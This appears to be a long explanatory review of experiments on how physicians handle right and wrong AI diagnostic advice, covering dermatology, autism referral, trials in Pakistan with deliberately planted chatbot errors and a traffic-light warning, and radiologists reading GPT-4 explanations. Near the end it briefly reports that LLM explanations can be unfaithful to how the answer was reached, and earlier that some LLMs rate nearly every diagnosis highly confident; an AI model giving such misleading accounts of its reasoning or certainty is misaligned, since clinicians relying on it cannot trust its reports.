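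The AI's advice made almost no difference to the dermatologists' accuracy. By the paper's counts, they classified 63.9% of the images correctly on their own and 64.9% after seeing the AI's estimate. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have scored 79.2%.

### What their caution cost

The dermatologists accepted 139 of the AI's 1,384 corrections, a RAIR of 10.04%, and kept 487 of 569 right answers when the AI was wrong, an RSR of 85.6%. In the formula for the 100 invented cases, these rates give

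65 + 10 × 0.856 + 20 × 0.1004 = 75.6,

which is barely more than the 75 the clinician gets right alone. The AI could correct 20 of her errors, and she accepts two of those corrections. She also loses 1.4 right answers to wrong advice. Resisting wrong advice perfectly would therefore gain her only another 1.4 cases, whereas accepting half of the corrections would gain her eight. Under-reliance is by far the more expensive error here.

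Physicians seem good at maintaining their own decisions, as Küper and colleagues say, but the dermatologists maintained their wrong decisions even more often than their right ones. They gave up 14.4% of right answers when the AI was wrong and 10.0% of wrong answers when it was right. Their RAIR and RSR add up to 0.96, slightly below the 1 that switching at random would give.

The scoring partly explains this. The middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 70 to 58 on a malignant lesion went from right to wrong, while one who moved from 30 to 58 was still marked wrong despite moving much further. A fairer score might lift the sum above 1, but probably not by much.

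Küper and colleagues report that the dermatologists distinguished right from wrong advice to some extent, since they moved their sliders further towards right advice than wrong advice. The difference was tiny, however, and may have little to do with spotting bad advice. The average includes cases in which the AI agreed with the dermatologists, which happened more often when the AI was right (67% of cases) than when it was wrong (at most 49%).

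### Which traits predicted reliance

Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system followed it more. So did those who tend to trust technology in general, apparently because they trusted this system more. Dermatologists with more years of experience trusted and followed it less. Three other traits predicted neither trust in the system nor following it: enjoying technology, believing that one can master it, and "need for cognition", the enjoyment of mental effort. Küper and colleagues suggest that need for cognition might matter if the AI gave reasons, because it gave their participants only a number.

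Dermatologists who trusted the AI more had higher RAIR and lower RSR, meaning they were more likely to switch to its diagnosis both when it was right and when it was wrong. This could still have improved their scores. When only the dermatologist or only the AI was right, it was the AI in 71% of cases, so even indiscriminate switching would have gained more correct answers than it lost. But trust was a weak predictor. The paper reports that it explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR, while the accompanying test statistic implies about 6%. The 24.1% looks like the correlation coefficient before squaring. Participants also rated their trust after using the system, so their reliance may have affected their trust too.

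The more experienced dermatologists were harder to mislead, but their accuracy did not rise significantly more than that of their less experienced colleagues. It rose by 0.7 points among those with up to five years in dermatology and by 1.1 points among the rest. The small group of radiologists in the lung-scan experiment were also more likely than novices to ignore correct advice.

Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from the slider, treating answers in the outer fifth at either end as confident. Confident dermatologists were right more often, moved less towards the advice and kept more of their right answers. Confidence had no significant relation to RAIR. The researchers conclude that high confidence isn't harmful in itself, but their measure can't really support this, because an answer between 41 and 60 counts as both unconfident and wrong, which builds in a link between confidence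 and accuracy. Someone who starts at 95 also has to move much further than someone at 65 to lose a right answer. The researchers recommend asking about confidence directly in future studies.

### Dermatology physicians who did change their minds

Dermatologists are not always reluctant to change a diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After giving a first answer, they saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported the LLM's answer, and then made a final choice.

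| | Küper and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Photographs | Written questions |
| AI alone (from the counts) | 79.2% | 87.5% |
| Physicians before advice | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| Physicians after advice | 64.9% | 82.6% |
| RAIR | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| RSR | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| Score in the 100 invented cases | 75.6 | 84.3 |

The physicians in the second study were easier to mislead but did far better. Their RAIR and RSR add up to 1.29, so they also had some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

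Part of that ability came from the passages, though they sometimes did harm. When physicians judged that at least one passage supported the AI's answer, they accepted 76.9% of its corrections but kept 8 of their 23 right answers when the AI was wrong. When they found no support, they accepted 34.0% of the corrections and kept 23 of 25 right answers. The passages helped overall because physicians found support more often for right advice (121 of 171 cases) than for wrong advice (23 of 48).

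It is hard to say why the two studies differ so much. The second AI was more accurate, its answers came with evidence, and physicians had to assess that evidence before they could revise their answers. A written question may also be easier to reconsider than a first impression of a photograph. Chanda and colleagues had no control group, so some physicians may have corrected themselves just by rereading the question.

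### Confidence in the autism study

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* avoids the slider problem by asking clinicians directly how confident they were. The 21 participants, about half still in training, each read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, they had software that underlines sentences matching the diagnostic criteria, counts them and suggests a diagnosis.

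Clinicians were right in 20 of 32 decisions (62.5%) when the software's suggestion was right and in 4 of 10 (40.0%) when it was wrong. Overall they did somewhat worse with the software than without it (57.1% against 66.7%), though the difference was not significant. Ten decisions is a very small sample, and six of them concerned one child whose record still contained, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism. Two of the six clinicians who saw the software's suggestion that the child did not have autism got the case right, against three of the six who read the same record without the software.

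The difference by training is larger but even less certain. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees got all four of their cases wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. The researchers infer that expertise protects against automation bias. The difference was statistically significant, but it depends on only four decisions by trainees.

Clinicians' average confidence was 1.33 with the software on and 1.09 with it off, on a scale where 1 means "confident" and 2 means "very confident". The researchers call this difference significant in their discussion, but its p-value was .058, just above the usual threshold of .05. Their test also treated the 84 decisions as independent, although each clinician made four of them. The software may have raised confidence, but the study doesn't establish that it did.

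Clinicians' confidence showed little sign of following their accuracy. With the software on, their confidence averaged 1.40 when its suggestion was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. Fully trained clinicians were much more confident than trainees (1.48 against 0.92) but only slightly more accurate (63.6% against 60.0%). Trainees' confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15 when the software was on, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%.

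### How confidence steers advice-taking

Clinicians who disagree with an AI tend to switch to its answer when their confidence is low and keep their own when it is high. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from laypeople. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 laypeople worked on abstract visual puzzles, and each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found the same tendency in 200 laypeople planning events. The more confident they were in their own planning, the less often they asked for the AI's advice and the less of it they used.

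This is a sensible way to handle advice as long as clinicians are more confident when they are more likely to be right. For example, the clinician in the 100 invented cases might switch only in the ten of her 30 disagreements with the AI where she feels least confident.

- If she is always least confident where she is wrong, all ten switches are corrections and she scores 85.
- If her confidence is unrelated to accuracy, about 6.7 switches are corrections and 3.3 are new errors, so she scores 78.3.
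- If she is least confident where she is right, she loses ten right answers and scores 65.

She switches equally often each time, so training her just to accept more advice, or less, would not address the problem. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports evidence for this from a general experiment on advice. People whose confidence more clearly separated their right answers from their wrong ones came closer to using advice optimally, even after controlling for their accuracy. Jussupow expects to find the same pattern in physicians.

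How well clinicians' confidence tracks the quality of their work seems to vary by group and task. Helm and colleagues found modest metacognitive sensitivity in dermatologists. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians' confidence in the assessments and plans they had written did not predict how complete independent raters found them. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were less confident, but their confidence matched the raters' judgments better.

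Advice also changes confidence, sometimes without improving the answer. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 laypeople to receive advice or not. Those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves. In the puzzle experiment, adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

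Agreement from an AI has a particularly strong effect on whether people keep their diagnosis. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with AI, participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it confirmed them. Their confidence also shifted more favourably after confirmation. It is reasonable to become more confident when a fairly accurate system agrees, but errors shared with the AI are then rarely corrected. In the dermatology experiment, the dermatologist and the AI were both initially wrong in 546 cases, and the dermatologist reached the right diagnosis in three of them.

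### When the AI's own confidence helps

The dermatologists had little besides the photograph to help them recognise wrong advice. Küper and colleagues had set the AI's estimate at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so it showed about the same confidence whether it was right or wrong. In Li and Steyvers's terms, the AI's metacognitive sensitivity was at chance.

Their experiment with dot colours indicates how much an informative score could add. The participants, laypeople who were right 55% of the time on their own, each worked with one of five AIs.

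| AI's accuracy | AI's metacognitive sensitivity | Participants' accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the participants, yet it helped them more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time. This is because scores that separate an AI's right answers from its wrong ones let a person know when to follow it. If the separation were perfect, a person could follow the AI in the 55% of cases where it was right and use their own judgment in the other 45%. If they were right in 55% of those as well, they would add about 25 points and reach 80%. With a 66% accurate AI whose scores are uninformative, the best they can do is follow it every time, which gives 66%.

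Clinicians are unlikely to see gains this large. A sensitivity of 0.99 is close to perfect, and Li and Steyvers found that sensitivity varies widely among real models. The participants also saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how much to trust a high or low score, while clinicians often get no such feedback.

Confidence ratings from some current LLMs would give clinicians very little information. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had LLMs play the clinician and rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and the models gave almost every leading diagnosis a 4 or a 5. Such ratings may still sway people. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were more confident in their own decisions when the AI displayed high certainty. A colour-coded reliability signal, which researchers have tried with physicians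 in Pakistan, can help only if the colours separate right answers from wrong ones better than these ratings do.

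## Wrong chatbot advice and a warning signal in two trials in Pakistan

Clinicians who cannot tell from an LLM's stated confidence when it is wrong need another safeguard against its errors. Hospitals could train them to question LLM answers, or could attach warnings to doubtful ones. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, a group led from Lahore University of Management Sciences, ran two randomised trials relevant to these safeguards. In the first, they examined how physicians with AI training handled errors planted in a chatbot's advice. In the second, they tested a traffic-light rating of such advice.

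### What the planted errors did to scores

The first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written patient cases), 264 cases in all. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each vignette, and could also use conventional sources. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's short summary of the trial.

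Both groups of 22 physicians saw the same six vignettes. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. In the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, they called these errors "subtle yet clinically significant" and expected trained doctors to be able to identify them. Three reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

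| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the raw gaps. The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the reasoning score.

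These averages understate the effect of the errors on the affected vignettes. If the second group did as well as the first on the three vignettes with unaltered advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. If the errors also had no effect on physicians who never opened the advice, they lowered scores by 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 points among those who did. Scores varied more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 against 19.7), as expected if some physicians followed an error while others caught it or never saw it.

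### Harm from bad advice or loss of good advice

The researchers conclude that wrong recommendations worsen physicians' performance by causing automation bias. But their control group received good advice, so they would have needed a group without any advice to show that. A physician who rejects a wrong recommendation and diagnoses the patient as well as she would have alone shows no automation bias. She will still probably score lower than a colleague who got the right answer from ChatGPT.

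The lung-scan experiment did include a trial without advice. Novices were 36 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice. Compared with no advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 22 points and right advice raised it by 14.

In Pakistan, the loss of the AI's help could account for a much larger share of the drop in scores. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial there, in which 58 physicians with LLM training diagnosed up to six vignettes with or without access to an LLM. Those with access scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The planted errors lowered scores by almost exactly that much per affected case, so the loss of help could in principle explain the entire drop. It probably doesn't, because the two trials may have differed in difficulty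 and scoring, and some physicians may well have followed an error they would have avoided alone. A physician who did so without going back to the patient's data was favouring the AI, in the terms of the lung-scan experiment, but we can't tell from the final scores how many did.

The first trial does not show that physicians using a chatbot whose advice was half wrong did worse than they would have without one. This matters to a hospital deciding whether to introduce a chatbot, because its alternative is no advice.

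### Wrong advice and prior attitudes in 45 studies

The drop in scores is consistent with earlier research. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Wrong advice lowered performance in nine of ten studies. The reviewers searched the literature in May 2025, before either Pakistani trial of planted errors, and only three of the studies they included used LLMs. The first trial therefore adds evidence about chatbots to a finding that came mostly from other kinds of AI.

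Jackson and colleagues also found that clinicians' prior attitudes influenced how readily they accepted an AI's recommendations in ten of 11 studies. These attitudes included trust in AI, confidence in their own ability and a preference for human advice. None of the studies tested whether prior attitudes affected performance, but such attitudes could help explain why wrong advice does so much damage. Clinicians who trust AI may accept its wrong advice along with the right advice, as the more trusting dermatologists did.

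In two of the studies, clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones. This is weak evidence that they could spot bad advice, since right advice matches a clinician's own answer more often, as with the dermatologists' sliders.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial settings. In 12 of the 45 studies, the researchers controlled the advice a simulated AI gave. Only two studies took place in real clinical environments, and only one followed changes in behaviour over time. The review is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but not of how often this happens in ordinary work.

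### AI training as a safeguard

All 44 physicians in the first trial had taken the 20-hour AI training course, but those who received advice with planted errors still scored 14 points lower. The training was therefore not enough to make wrong advice harmless. It may have reduced the harm, but this is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

The earlier Pakistani trial has the same limitation. Its researchers saw the result as a sign of a "critical need for AI education", but they randomised only access to the LLM, and every participant had received the education. The trial also gives some reason to doubt that training teaches physicians when to rely on an LLM, since the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it. Those physicians must have left some good advice unused, while similar physicians in the later trial appear to have accepted bad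 advice. A course that simply made physicians more sceptical would lead them to accept less bad advice but also to ignore more good advice.

Other evidence on training is thin and not very encouraging. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which education had no effect on clinicians' trust in AI, another in which knowledge of AI had no effect on performance, and a third in which it had a harmful effect.

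The content of the courses may be part of the reason. Skill in writing prompts is little use when the recommendation is ready-made, and knowing that LLMs make mistakes is not enough to identify which recommendation contains one. The planted errors were medical, so physicians had to compare the advice with the patient's details to find them. Practising this might help more than lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combines an introductory lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with an exercise using a chatbot. To find out whether any such course protects patients, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to take it or not, then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

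### A traffic light for each recommendation

A warning about a specific recommendation could help where a general attitude cannot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, posted as a preprint in June under the title *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians judged six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors for both groups.

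One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, next to each recommendation, a numerical rating with a coloured light. Three LLMs had each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the light depended on the average. In the registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the researchers set these rules:

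- Red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
- Orange if the average reaches that accuracy but is below 100%.
- Green only if the average is 100%.

Green lights must be rare under these rules, because a single rating of 99% turns the light orange. Averaging can also hide a low rating from one model. If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% from the three models would average 87% and produce an orange light.

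The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also produced the advice, so only two of the ratings came from other models.

The group with the signal scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal probably helped in this experiment, but the benefit could be very small or quite large.

The two trials' scores are on different scales, so comparing them cannot show that the signal recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial. In an early registration of the first trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the best top diagnosis earned two points, the same as one fully correct next step. In the second trial, it earned 18 points and a fully correct next step earned one, according to a copy of the registration published by Syfrah (2026). The second trial's score therefore depends far more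 on getting the final diagnosis right.

### Checking the advice or obeying the signal

The researchers designed the light to direct physicians' attention, and they see the result as a way to "preserve clinical judgment". On this view, a red light makes a physician go back to the patient's data and look for the error. But the light is also advice. A physician might treat red as "wrong" and orange as "probably right", and so rely on three AIs instead of one without exercising any more judgment than before.

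A red light casts doubt on ChatGPT's diagnosis but offers no alternative, so a physician who obeys it still has to find the right answer herself. This counts against the idea that the gain came from obedience alone. However, she could discard the advice without examining what was wrong with it and diagnose the patient unaided, which would also raise scores if the planted errors were misleading enough.

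The two explanations differ most clearly when the light is red and the advice is right. A physician who responds by checking the advice will lose some time but usually keep it, while one who simply obeys the light will reject it. The 7.6-point gain averages over right and wrong advice, so it cannot show whether physicians with the signal also rejected more good advice. Researchers could test this by giving some physicians lights that are unrelated to whether the advice is correct, and by recording physicians' initial assessments to calculate RAIR and RSR.

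The design also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of ChatGPT's accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both. The figure is identical for every case, so it cannot help anyone tell good recommendations from bad. It may even have done harm by raising physicians' trust in the advice. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which showing clinicians an AI's performance figures had that effect, and ChatGPT's test results did not measure the accuracy of advice that researchers had deliberately corrupted half the time. If the figure did raise trust, the light might work better without it.

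### When the rating is wrong

A falsely reassuring signal may be worse than none. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, dermatology physicians judged whether the cited passages supported an LLM's answer, and their judgments worked as quite a good informal warning signal. The LLM was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated the passages found support, and on 65.8% when they did not. But when physicians saw support for a wrong answer, they gave up most of their own right answers, which they otherwise almost always kept. The physicians were not randomly assigned to see supportive passages, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference.

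Displays of an AI's certainty may carry a similar risk. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the AI conveyed high certainty. Qazi and colleagues sensibly reserved green for unanimous certainty, but a physician could still read orange as permission to stop checking.

The second trial provides little evidence of how often the light would be wrong in practice. Every physician saw the same prepared recommendations, so the trial tested the light on only six of them, however many physicians took part. The planted errors were probably also unusually easy for the rating models to detect. When a researcher corrupts a correct recommendation, the result is an error that another LLM can detect if it can produce the right answer itself. An LLM's natural errors tend to occur where the case is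 difficult or its knowledge is poor, and other LLMs trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. GPT-5.1 is especially likely to approve an answer that it would have given itself.

If the ratings turned out to be very reliable, a hospital might have little reason to show physicians the red recommendations, because the software could withhold them or generate new ones. Asking a physician to check makes most sense when the ratings are informative but often wrong, which is also when it matters most that she checks the recommendation instead of simply following the rating.

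### Warnings when errors are rarer

Half of the recommendations in the second trial were wrong. Chanda and colleagues' tests suggest that error rates for real systems vary widely. Without access to sources, GPT-5 correctly answered 92.7% of their multiple-choice dermatology questions and 77.1% of open-ended questions based on recent case reports. Gemma 3, a weaker model, scored 76.9% and 37.5%. A real chatbot could therefore be wrong half the time, but it would be a weak model facing unusual cases. Published case reports often describe such cases, and everyday patients may well be easier.

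When the chatbot makes fewer errors, a larger share of red lights fall on correct recommendations. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. The table applies these invented rates to 100 recommendations.

| | Half the advice wrong | One-tenth of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red light on wrong advice | 40 | 8 |
| Red light on right advice | 5 | 9 |
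| No red light on wrong advice | 10 | 2 |
| No red light on right advice | 45 | 81 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 47% |

Rejecting all advice marked with a red light works well when half the advice is wrong. But when a tenth is wrong, a physician who does this rejects nine right recommendations for every eight wrong ones. She may also learn to ignore the colour altogether, which is a concern for traffic-light alerts in live care, such as those in Kenyan primary care clinics.

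The 7.6-point gain would shrink as well. If the signal had no effect on cases with right advice, it must have raised scores by 15.2 points on cases with wrong advice, and with a tenth of the advice wrong the average gain would be only 1.5 points. If it instead lowered scores by two points where the advice was right, it must have raised them by 17.2 where the advice was wrong. The overall effect would then be

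0.1 × 17.2 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.1.

A loss too small for a trial of 72 physicians to detect would be enough to cancel the benefit, so the case for the signal depends heavily on how often physicians reject good advice.

Like the break-even for the lung scans, these calculations assume that physicians' vigilance does not depend on the error rate. If physicians become less watchful when errors are rare, a good warning would be more valuable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more with suggestions that were wrong for 12. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Because all 27 began with the ten correct suggestions, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions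 reduced their vigilance.

Physicians at work may also have less time than the 12.5 minutes per vignette that the trials allowed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

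There is some evidence that physicians in working clinics don't adopt LLM assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that supported referrals to specialists. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and it did little better than chance. This test would probably have detected systematic copying, but it could easily have missed a physician who accepted an occasional wrong answer.

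## How the form of an explanation affects radiologists' checking

An explanation, unlike a red light, contains claims about the patient that a physician can compare with the scan. These claims might help her find an error, but they might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three forms of LLM advice on 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from the Image Challenge, a *New England Journal of Medicine* case series. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options.

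The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4:

- a short answer, with a single diagnosis and little or no reasoning (63 words on average)
- a list of five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, each with a brief justification (209 words)
- a step-by-step answer, with a single diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it (189 words).

The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. In the table, "followed" means that the radiologist's final diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first one listed if GPT-4 gave several. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right and the second is for cases in which it was wrong.

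| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (24 more had no AI) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases GPT-4 got wrong, out of 20 | 5 | 7 (4 if any of the five counts) | 4 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed right advice | 90.1%, 81.2% | 87.7%, 75.0% | 90.8%, 94.0% |
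| Followed wrong advice | 25.0%, 30.6% | 63.3%, 80.0% | 30.4% (explanation always wrong) |

Only the step-by-step answers clearly improved on working without AI. They also beat the list by 9.7 points and the short answer by 7.2. The interval for the advantage over the short answer runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true difference could be close to zero.

GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists. Its advice was right in 80% of cases, and the step-by-step group followed at least 90.8% of that correct advice, so the group's accuracy was between 73% and 80%. Radiologists without AI must therefore have scored roughly 60% to 68%.

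Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish. If some formats made people more likely to drop out, the groups may not have been fully comparable.

### One case as a list and as a step-by-step answer

The paper illustrates the formats with a 59-year-old woman who had four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormal bone in the spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented layer of the eye, and it had spread.

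GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses was, in order, metastatic carcinoma (a cancer distinct from melanoma that has spread), orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor (a non-cancerous inflammation), orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis. The list did not include melanoma, but GPT-4's step-by-step answer was metastatic melanoma of the eye.

| Finding | Use in the list | Use in the step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
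| Masses in the liver, nodes and spine | Main evidence for carcinoma | Evidence that a melanoma has spread |
| Mass in the eye socket | Possibly another place the carcinoma has reached | The original tumour |
| Several years of blindness | Not used | Suggests a long-standing disease that began in the eye |
| Removal of the eye | Not used | Fits a severe melanoma |

A radiologist could read the list without finding a false statement about carcinoma. It does spread to the liver and bones, and it fits the scans better than the other four diagnoses. The mistake is assuming that the cancer started elsewhere and later reached the eye, which the list mentions only as a possibility. The list compares the five diagnoses with one another, so carcinoma looks strong because the other four are weak, and the list never mentions the years of blindness, which point to the cancer having started in the eye.

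Suppose GPT-4 had instead given a step-by-step argument for carcinoma. It would have had to connect the findings, and one step would have been that the eye tumour had spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body. A radiologist could then ask where that cancer was and why the eye had been blind for years. An argument for a single diagnosis makes it easier to see which findings it depends on and which it leaves out.

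The steps in an explanation can also be wrong when the conclusion is right. GPT-4's answer included the heading "Pathological Confirmation", but the case included no tissue results. It stated only that surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue. A careful reader would notice the error.

In the example, GPT-4 gave the wrong diagnosis in the list and the right one in the step-by-step answer. Radiologists who simply copied its diagnosis would have done better with the step-by-step answer, so the example does not show that this format helped anyone catch an error.

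### Whether radiologists used the steps to catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step answers worked because radiologists could judge from the reasoning whether GPT-4 was right. This would be system-monitoring based on evidence about the patient. The comparison with the list seems to support their explanation, since radiologists followed 30% of wrong step-by-step diagnoses but 63% to 80% of wrong diagnoses at the top of a list.

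Radiologists who saw a short answer with almost no reasoning followed wrong advice just as rarely as the step-by-step group (25.0% and 30.6%). The step-by-step group's lead over them therefore probably came from other differences. GPT-4 was right on one more case when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists followed its right answers slightly more often.

In a statistical model that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high in the step-by-step group as in the short-answer group, and 2.8 times as high as in the list group. Better advice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the model cannot show whether the rest came from catching errors or from accepting more right answers.

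Another result casts doubt on the idea that radiologists checked the steps. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, the step-by-step group followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound (90.8%). If the radiologists had relied on the steps, some should have hesitated over the faulty ones. They may have noticed the faults but known the diagnosis anyway, or they may have skimmed the text and judged the diagnosis by itself.

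The list is the more worrying format. It had more words than the step-by-step answer, so the reason is not a lack of explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the possibilities look complete. They cite work by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, who showed people branching diagrams of possible causes and studied how well they judged what was missing. This could explain the eye case. But GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 13 cases and second in another three, so in three of its seven errors the right answer was on the list. In those three cases, the likelier problem is that the radiologists trusted the order.

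Lists did no visible harm when GPT-4 was reliable. In a further analysis, the researchers included only cases in which its diagnosis and explanation were equally right, or equally wrong, in all three formats. Accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with the steps, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI. GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all of these cases for scores to be this high, so the results provide little evidence about how well radiologists catch its mistakes.

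All the figures for wrong advice depend on four to seven errors per format, and the errors were not the same across formats. Some of the difference between 30% and 80% may be due to the list group having seen more believable mistakes. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital where several of the researchers work, was too confident when it announced the results. It warned that "short answers and unelaborated lists can foster misplaced confidence", but short answers produced no more misplaced agreement than the steps did.

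Even a radiologist who checks every step of an LLM's explanation may not be checking how the LLM reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that LLM explanations can be unfaithful in this way. Finding a fault in the explanation is still a good reason to look again, but finding none is weaker evidence about the diagnosis, because an LLM can write a sensible justification for a diagnosis it reached in some other way.

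### Earlier experiments with chest X-rays

Before LLMs could explain a diagnosis, researchers were already studying how physicians handle wrong advice about X-rays. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment led by the psychologist Susanne Gaube, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays, with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

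Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Labelling the advice as AI-produced had no significant effect on either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they still followed it. A hospital therefore can't assume that radiologists who say they are sceptical of AI will resist its errors.

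As in the first Pakistani trial, nobody worked without advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice.

Gaube and colleagues also call some physicians "susceptible", meaning that they misdiagnosed both patients for whom they had wrong advice. Of the radiologists, 27.5% were susceptible, 28.3% resisted the wrong advice both times, and 44.2% resisted it once. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, we would expect 25%, 25% and 50%. The results are very close to this, so we have little reason to think some radiologists are especially gullible. Among the other physicians, 41.7% were wrong both times and 17.3% resisted both times, which is also not far from what we would expect if each had a 38% chance of resisting each time.

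The kind of case seems to have mattered more. The gap between right and wrong advice was large for two X-rays that tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. A physician without help may overlook disease in these areas, and she will also find it hard to notice when the advice has overlooked it.

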